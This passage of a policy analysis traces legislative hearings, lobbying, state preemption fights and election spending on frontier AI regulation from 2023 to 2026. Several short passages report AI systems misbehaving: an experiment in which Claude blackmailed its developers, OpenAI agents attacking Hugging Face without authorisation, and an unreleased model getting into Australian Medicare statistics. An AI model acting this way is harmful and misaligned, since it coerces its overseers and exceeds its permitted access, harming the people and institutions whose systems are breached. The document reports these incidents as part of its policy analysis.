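Some of the imbalance is normal for this stage of lawmaking. Ban and colleagues found that House committees without a bill in front of them tend to invite more companies and researchers and fewer unions. Most of the "Oversight of AI" hearings were not about a particular bill, and their witnesses fit that pattern. A third of them (seven of 21) were academics, compared with an average of about 9 per cent from universities and think tanks at House hearings, and none represented a union. But the industry's share was several times the usual corporate share of nearly 9 per cent, so the lack of a bill probably explains only part of the imbalance. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a committee that wants to know how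 these models work has to ask those companies or people who have worked for them.

Shared language is weak evidence of influence. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of Nvidia both used the metaphor of a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle. But Booker used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified at the third, so he did not get it from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from somebody else in the industry.

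People who expected large benefits from AI could still favour strict rules. Russell valued artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do most mental work as well as people), at $14 quadrillion or more, but he had signed the pause letter and wanted a regulator. Leach writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But the licensing framework Blumenthal published with Hawley about six weeks after the second hearing would have let a public body refuse a developer a licence.

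Blumenthal's remarks about cancer and climate change support Leach better, because he made them after Altman and dropped Altman's caveat. But both examples were already common. A better test would compare what senators said about AI before and after the hearings, with colleagues who did not attend as a control group.

### Altman's second answer on licensing

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* describes a mostly good-humoured discussion about staying ahead of China. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, contrasted American "entrepreneurial freedom" with European "command and control". All four witnesses were company executives who wanted Congress to make AI projects easier to build and finance, and none had Marcus's role of pointing out what Altman had left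 unsaid.

Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". But he did want a single federal framework with a "light touch", and said it was hard to imagine OpenAI complying with 50 different sets of regulations.

The two answers are hard to reconcile, though Altman was responding to different questions. In 2023 he had suggested licences only above a high threshold and wanted to spare smaller companies and open-source developers. In 2025 Cruz described a system as heavy-handed and then asked Altman about it. Still, Altman's original proposal centred on an agency that would license the most capable models, which requires approving them in advance. He told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous and made no exception for a narrow licence.

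By the 2025 hearing, Republicans controlled the Senate, the White House opposed strict rules and OpenAI was building very large data centres. Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had supported licensing before Blumenthal's subcommittee in September 2023, also spent the 2025 hearing asking for fewer obstacles. A company's support for regulation at a hearing is therefore poor evidence of what it will support two years later. Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimony was public, however, so anyone can compare the two.

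Three days after the Commerce hearing, a House committee released the text of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed it as part of a budget bill two weeks after the hearing. The executives' testimony probably came too late to have prompted the proposal, but Altman's complaint about 50 sets of rules gave its supporters an argument.

### AGI and superintelligence before two committees

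The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party met in June 2025, while the Senate was arguing about the moratorium. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, committee members asked about dangers that politicians had rarely mentioned a few months earlier. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, whether a country that lost control of its AI could create a threat independent of any government. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI that automates AI research. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members.

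Concern about China had put safety on the agenda of a committee that was not set up to deal with it. Several members feared both losing control of AI, which was a reason to slow down, and losing to China, which was a reason to speed up. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts suggested an agreement similar to the Geneva Conventions to limit extreme uses of AI, which would address both fears if China complied.

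Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system follows human values, so a regulator would have trouble deciding whether a company had complied. Less than a week after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Several Republican senators had opposed it before the hearing, so fear of AGI probably did not decide the vote.

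In Canada, the ethics committee of the House of Commons heard a much more restrictive proposal. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, told its members that the priority was to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he wanted a national and international ban first, then rules on technologies with both safe and dangerous uses. He argued that officially recognising the risk would be a first step towards stigmatising work on superintelligence.

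ControlAI itself claims that its work led to hearings in Canada. If it is right, private briefings there led fairly directly to public testimony.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Before the attack on Hugging Face, many legislators were still learning the basics. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reports that at a House hearing in December 2025, members of both parties admitted they did not know how rules on AI threats would work. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, called it an "exploratory exercise" for members who were not experts. On 4 June 2026, five weeks before the attack, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models and AI agents were changing cybersecurity. The witnesses listed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* included a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum,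 an industry body.

The attack gave the Senate something specific to investigate. Hawley, now chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management, was already investigating OpenAI when he held the "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September. A week earlier, Bernie Sanders had presented a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency it proposes would be a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The day before the hearing, President Trump and six technology executives had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety.

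*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes how Hawley repeatedly raised liability, arguing that a company whose AI agents do harm should pay for it, like any manufacturer of a faulty product. At the first Altman hearing, he had asked about giving people harmed by AI a federal right to sue, so the attack gave him a much better example for a remedy he already favoured.

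Liability would encourage companies to prevent harms that a court can measure, such as the cost of repairing a hacked network. It would do less to prevent extinction, after which nobody could sue, or any disaster that would cost more than the company owns.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, explained why ordinary supervision was failing. By then, agents could do tasks that take human experts days, and they worked so fast and in such numbers that companies used other AI systems to watch them. Painter wanted companies and the government to publish more about what the models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators agreed with him about public reporting. Blumenthal dismissed the accord, which Trump had called "morally binding", because a company could decide it was no longer bound.

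Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a small forecasting group, published his opening statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent only six days on site. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

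Kokotajlo also proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, which a regulator could measure. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs this way. If the government made them reduce that to, say, 10 per cent, the race to automate research would slow and they would have more computing power for safety work and customers. Deciding what counts as research would be hard, because a company could call the same experiment a product test. Krishnan's report mentions no senator pursuing the idea, although several supported more transparency, which would burden the companies much less. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

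### Company staff and former employees in New York

Five days later all 51 members of the New York City Council met to question AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, argued that the city had to act because the federal government was letting companies regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath and that the council subpoenaed a fifth company, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The city then began to pursue legal action.

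The threat of a subpoena may have encouraged the other four to attend. They also had other reasons, since two were publicly asking for regulation and each would have looked evasive if only its rivals had come. The only company the council is known to have tried to compel did not appear. A subpoena is useful only if a court will enforce it, and enforcement can take much longer than a council is willing to wait for a hearing.

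The presence of former employees made a clearer difference. No other witness on Altman's panel in May 2023 had worked at OpenAI, so none could compare his account with their own experience there. Saunders and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave the Senate an insider's account in September 2024, but no frontier AI company testified at that hearing. The New York City Council heard from former employees and company staff on the same day. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Jacob Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies continued as they were, and that extinction could follow. Company staff answered that their products already improved people's lives and that they were focused on safety.

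A company could not easily dismiss these critics as ignorant of the technology. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also challenged the argument about China that had been prominent at earlier hearings. He warned that the United States could be "racing to build" its own adversary, and that misaligned AI might eventually be a greater threat than China's AI programme (RTTNews, 2026).

Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. She added that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". The answer was frustrating, but Dwyer's standard may prove more useful than a percentage. Any estimate would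 have been a guess, but another committee can ask OpenAI for its case that a particular model can be kept under control.

The New York City Council already had bills to discuss. One would prohibit companies from selling or using certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had checked them and a person could shut them down. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $25,000. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* also describes a proposal to let people sue companies that failed to guard against foreseeable misuse. People whose complaints led to a penalty could receive a quarter of the money. The bills gave companies specific proposals to accept or oppose, and their representatives were open to some of the ideas. But a city can do little about a model trained in another state, and Google's representative, Alice Friend, argued for a federal framework.

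### What OpenAI told Australia

Australia's inquiry into AI began before its most important subject, the breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI's agents, was public. The government backed the opposition's plan for a joint select committee on 20 August 2026, as Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) announced in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's mandate covered the economy, law, security and society. The campaign group GetUp hosted a petition complaining that the public had only until 14 September to send in evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach about ten days after that deadline.

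The committee therefore already had members, powers and planned hearings when the incident became public, which let it question OpenAI in Sydney less than two weeks later. The Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing took place more than eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The company said the model had not accessed personal health records. Altman declined to appear at the inquiry, so Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States and began with an apology.

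Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email. This was probably the most important admission of the day, because it meant Australia depended on the company responsible for the breach to find and report it. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now used a low double-digit percentage of its computing power to improve alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

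Some of what Kwon promised had already happened. Staff now monitored training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use, and OpenAI had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had apologised in a blog post the week before. The hearing can't have caused these steps, though the prospect of it may have hurried them. The hearing did get the company to explain the delay in public and answer follow-up questions.

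Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government systems. He said it would have told the government within days if it had found one. Both companies said they would welcome a law on reporting incidents, which the government was already considering. Such a law would be a modest burden for companies that now claimed to report quickly, but it would make that promise enforceable.

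The same system can move slowly without an incident. In an earlier inquiry, an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI in November 2024, as iTnews reported in *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The Australian Government (2026) published its formal response on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months later.

In New York, former employees described the companies' culture from the inside, but Menin's main question was about a probability that nobody can measure. The Australian committee got more specific answers from Kwon because it asked about one breach, with known dates and an injured party. A committee that asked about a specific incident and also had a former employee to explain which records the company keeps would be less likely to settle for an apology.

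### The argument over open hearings

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) urged the next Senate majority leader to hold public hearings early in 2027 and set a timetable for legislation. Merve Hickok had warned the House Oversight Committee in March 2023, two months before Altman's hearing, that the country lacked the laws and expertise it needed. She and Marc Rotenberg partly blame Chuck Schumer's nine closed forums for Congress's failure, because the press and public could not learn what the proposals were or why they mattered.

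Secrecy was probably not the main obstacle. Blumenthal's subcommittee held its six public hearings in the same two years, some with far more press attention than most hearings get, and Congress did not pass its licensing framework either. The hearings showed that no leader had to bring any of the proposals to a vote, and Hickok and Rotenberg's demand for a timetable addresses that problem more directly.

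Jensen Huang of Nvidia declined to testify in June but answered questions at the December hearings on chips and China, one of which was private. Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that his conduct showed why Congress could not leave the industry to police itself. The Associated Press reported that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Without one, the Judiciary, Commerce, Banking and Homeland Security committees could each keep holding hearings on the part of the subject it controls, and the sponsors of a broad bill on frontier models would have to satisfy several chairs.

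## How companies and critics contest the warnings

When no bill is close to passing, a company loses little by agreeing at a hearing that AI is dangerous. Once a rule becomes likely, companies can estimate what it would cost them, and some start to oppose it. They hire lobbyists, give legislators technical advice and proposed wording, spend money on elections, and argue that the rule would do more harm than good. Other companies and campaign groups use the same methods to get stricter rules.

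### Lobbyists

In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. One lobbyist often has several clients, so Tanglis and O’Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and trade associations accounted for 82 per cent of these pairings, and unions, universities and campaign groups for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55.

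Tanglis and O’Grady work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules. They counted every lobbyist whose disclosure forms mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres even once during the year. Many of these lobbyists' clients were in health care, finance or the media, and a hospital group probably cares more about how doctors may use AI than about whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control. Tanglis and O’Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't show this, because companies hire more lobbyists when they expect legislation, whether or not the lobbying stops it.

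Frontier developers initially did almost no lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI spent $1.53 million, and Nvidia, which uses a different accounting method, spent $2.15 million. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

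Anthropic publicly supports stricter rules, so these sums do not measure opposition to regulation. Infobae reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on child safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between rivals, so companies might need such protection before they could coordinate the pace of development, which Dario Amodei proposed in September.

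The totals also don't show whom officials listen to. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called Andreessen Horowitz first about decisions that could affect AI companies. The venture capital firm has large investments in AI.

### Expertise and draft text

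Much of the lobbying looks like teaching. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists considered this approach a success because bills to regulate AI had not advanced. This is weak evidence that the approach worked, since most bills fail anyway. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that software lobbyists were also helping to shape California's main AI bill and were already talking to legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois who had not yet introduced bills. Lobbyists involved that early can influence basic choices, such as whether a law applies to the company that builds a model or only to businesses that use it.

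Political scientists call the worst outcome regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. Under this definition, persuading a legislator to fix a badly written clause is not regulatory capture. The researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, showing them a list of methods and asking which ones companies were using to influence American policy.

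Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Examples included the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and companies' voluntary safety policies, which can become the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details of how a model was trained, in 9. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than legislators do, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

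Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic worry that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Most did not think capture had already happened. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic and describes the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. Some of this disagreement is about what the public interest is. The experts gave Wei and colleagues 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people with different goals won't agree on whether a policy is a case of capture.

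The interviews record what experts had noticed or suspected, so they can't show how well any of these methods work. They are also out of date. In early 2024, before AI companies' executives and investors had put large sums into elections, only four experts thought donations were an important method.

### How two representatives changed their views

In 2024 Politico described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would give China the lead. Politico reported that the campaign had already caused important legislators to soften their statements about the danger.

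Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote in 2023 that AI "freaks me out". By 2024 he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on frontier models. He told Politico that fear might be justified but was not enough to base a law on, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He told Politico that requiring licences for frontier models was "the wrong path" and that more of his colleagues now doubted the models were so dangerous. He said they recognised that AI could do serious harm but did not believe "an army of evil robots" would take over the world.

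The order of events is consistent with successful lobbying, but other explanations are also plausible. Obernolte is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, so he depended less on visitors than most members did. GPT-4 had also been in use for about a year without a catastrophe. Lieu's question was a reasonable one for a legislator, regardless of who had encouraged him to ask it.

Both men's positions changed. By September 2026 Lieu had a bill for an AI kill switch and was campaigning for a select committee. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would make the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined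 a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted without meaningful human oversight.

This answered Lieu's 2024 question fairly precisely, but the draft would also have frozen some state laws for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Much of the argument was now about whether Congress or the states should regulate frontier models.

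### One national rule

Several states passed AI laws while Congress was still debating. Technology companies and the White House responded by asking for preemption, a national law or order that overrides or blocks state laws. Their best argument is that state rules can be hard to satisfy together. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

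The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the trade group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption would raise productivity.

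Schruers also argues that inconsistent laws are hardest on small businesses. This is a reasonable objection to many rules on the use of AI, but it hardly applies to laws on frontier safety. A Utah bill, for example, covered only developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

Supporters of preemption also often bring up China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that the United States should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China". American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so a long halt in the United States could let China catch up. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident would slow a company much less, so the argument is much stronger against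 a moratorium than against the rules most states were considering.

The first attempt at preemption was the ten-year moratorium that the House put in its 2025 budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, adopting an amendment from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The margin overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted with the majority after a compromise with Blackburn fell apart. By September he was saying that the idea was "not at all dead", Butler (2025) recalls in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*.

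In November President Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The plan, described in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws.

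The administration could still pressure legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the state's frontier bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Opposing the White House did not end the career of the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who defeated a sitting senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued but before any court ruled. Connecticut's governor signed a new AI law even though the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

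In a list of principles given to Congress in March 2026, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or punish developers when other people used their products illegally. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that states could still enforce general laws against fraud. The June draft proposed that Congress regulate the largest developers and that states, in exchange, stop regulating how models are built. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the freeze on state laws. So did 203 state legislators from 42 states, who warned that companies would use it to get other protections struck down in court.

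Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, would require large developers to publish safety information, report incidents and accept outside audits. It would also bar states from adding duties in those three areas. In September, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but he still hoped for a vote in December.

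After the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan changed the terms on 19 November by proposing "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws counted as more protective. A floor would also leave in place much of the variation between state laws that companies complain about. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte had not accepted the change by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. A year and a half after the Senate's vote, Congress had still not preempted the states' AI laws.

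Companies do support some of the rules in these bills. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both backed disclosure and outside auditing. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave several reasons why a company might want regulation. Some executives may sincerely care about public safety. Others may want a law that requires what their company already does, which would cost it little and force competitors to catch up.

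### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the midterms, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and those on Anthropic's share come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

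| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main donors | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its committee Public First Action |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported | 10 of 17 |

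Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway, so its higher success rate is not evidence that its money worked better. According to an Intercept analysis described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), only 5 per cent of the two largest AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections.

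Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Two races can't show how much the money matters in general, but they do show that spending millions didn't guarantee either side a win.

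Donors also could not rely on a winning candidate's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that the group's early campaign advertisements rarely mentioned AI, so voters would not have known that they were judging a candidate's position on it.

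Political spending can also frighten legislators who are not its targets. But Bores's defeat alarmed OpenAI's employees too, and after they objected, Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado. Leading the Future's spokesman replied that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

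### Whether the evidence is good enough for a law

One serious objection is that legislators have too little evidence to regulate superintelligence. A law has to specify what it forbids, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and a rule based on a wrong guess could impose real costs without preventing any harm. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) argued that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent problems. It cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It accepted that advanced AI would eventually need safeguards, but saw "plenty of time" because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as a human technician.

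That estimate of the time available soon looked doubtful. Fourteen months later, Chris Painter of METR told senators that agents could do tasks that take human experts days. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. The attack weakens the case for waiting, which depended on slow progress, though it does not prove that AI could cause human extinction.

Another reply is that some rules, such as mandatory incident reporting, produce the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that industries facing regulation have often called for more research to delay it. It also says that a large majority of computer science academics have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties are a reason to check the academics' arguments, but they do not make the arguments wrong. The objection is still strong against a permanent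 ban on superintelligence, which would require much better evidence than a rule on audits or incident reports.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics also worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud and sexualised deepfakes. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for people whom a faulty system has denied a loan. Companies may prefer to discuss distant risks, because a law on present harms would affect products they are selling now.

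Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

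The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But they don't show what happens in a legislature, where time is limited, and a headline in a survey has a much weaker effect than months of news coverage. Still, the record in Washington does not suggest that concern about extinction took over the agenda. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) lists the main aims of the March framework as protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating the public. None of them is about losing control of AI. Some remedies would also help with both present and future harms, since an auditor with access to a company's records could look for present failures and signs of future danger.

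### Whether safety groups are another industry lobby

The groups that warn about AI have rich supporters too. Public First outspent Leading the Future, and a leading AI company gave half the money raised by Public First's main committee. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that these donors want rules that Anthropic can afford to follow but a new competitor can't.

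Companies still dominate ordinary lobbying, and not all safety groups want what Anthropic wants. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, which would stop Anthropic's main business. Two technology trade groups were willing to support the freeze on state laws, but Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, opposed it.

The claim that safety rules protect large firms from competition is also weaker for frontier models than for most products. One expert told Wei and colleagues that it "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, because small companies can't afford to compete. Another said that AI developers had yet to make their products a commercial success, so they were not trying to keep out competitors. That reason no longer holds, because the companies now have large businesses to protect.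 A company just above the $500 million threshold would also find audits every six months harder to pay for than Anthropic would.

Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine what each proposal would require of it. A law that only copied its existing safety policy would require almost nothing new. The June draft would give outside auditors full access to Anthropic's records, staff and systems, and would subject it to the same daily penalties as OpenAI and Google.

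## From discussion to the first rules on advanced AI

The first American rules on frontier models were promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. In September 2026 the heads of six companies made another set of promises to a different president. Congress adopted no binding rules between those dates, but the European Union, California and New York did.

### Why governments start with soft rules

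A government that wants to respond within weeks has few tools. A president can invite company heads to the White House and publish what they agree to without a vote. An executive order needs only the president's signature. A new institute can start as a team inside an existing department. A reporting requirement usually needs a law, but legislators find it easier to support than a ban because companies can keep their products and their main expense is paperwork.

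These measures also attract little opposition because they leave the main disagreement unresolved. A senator who fears extinction and one who thinks the danger is hype can both accept that a company should describe its safety tests. Collingridge advised that decisions made with limited knowledge should be easy to correct, so a soft first rule can be sensible as well as convenient, although the next government can also cancel it easily.

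Some of the content of soft rules on AI has later turned up in statutes, which suggests that soft rules can lead to binding ones. But politicians have also kept collecting new promises when the old ones proved inadequate, which suggests that soft rules can replace binding ones too.

### White House promises and orders

Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 May 2023. On 21 July, those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta agreed to eight voluntary commitments. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to publish what the models could and could not do, and to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy).

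In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had signed the commitments. The average score was 53 per cent overall but 17 per cent on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the 17 per cent figure probably understates what they did to protect weights.

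The commitments came from private talks between the White House and companies, not from Sam Altman's Senate hearing two months earlier. Altman asked for safety tests and outside audits at the hearing, but the talks had already begun when he testified, and the commitments don't include his central proposal, a licensing agency.

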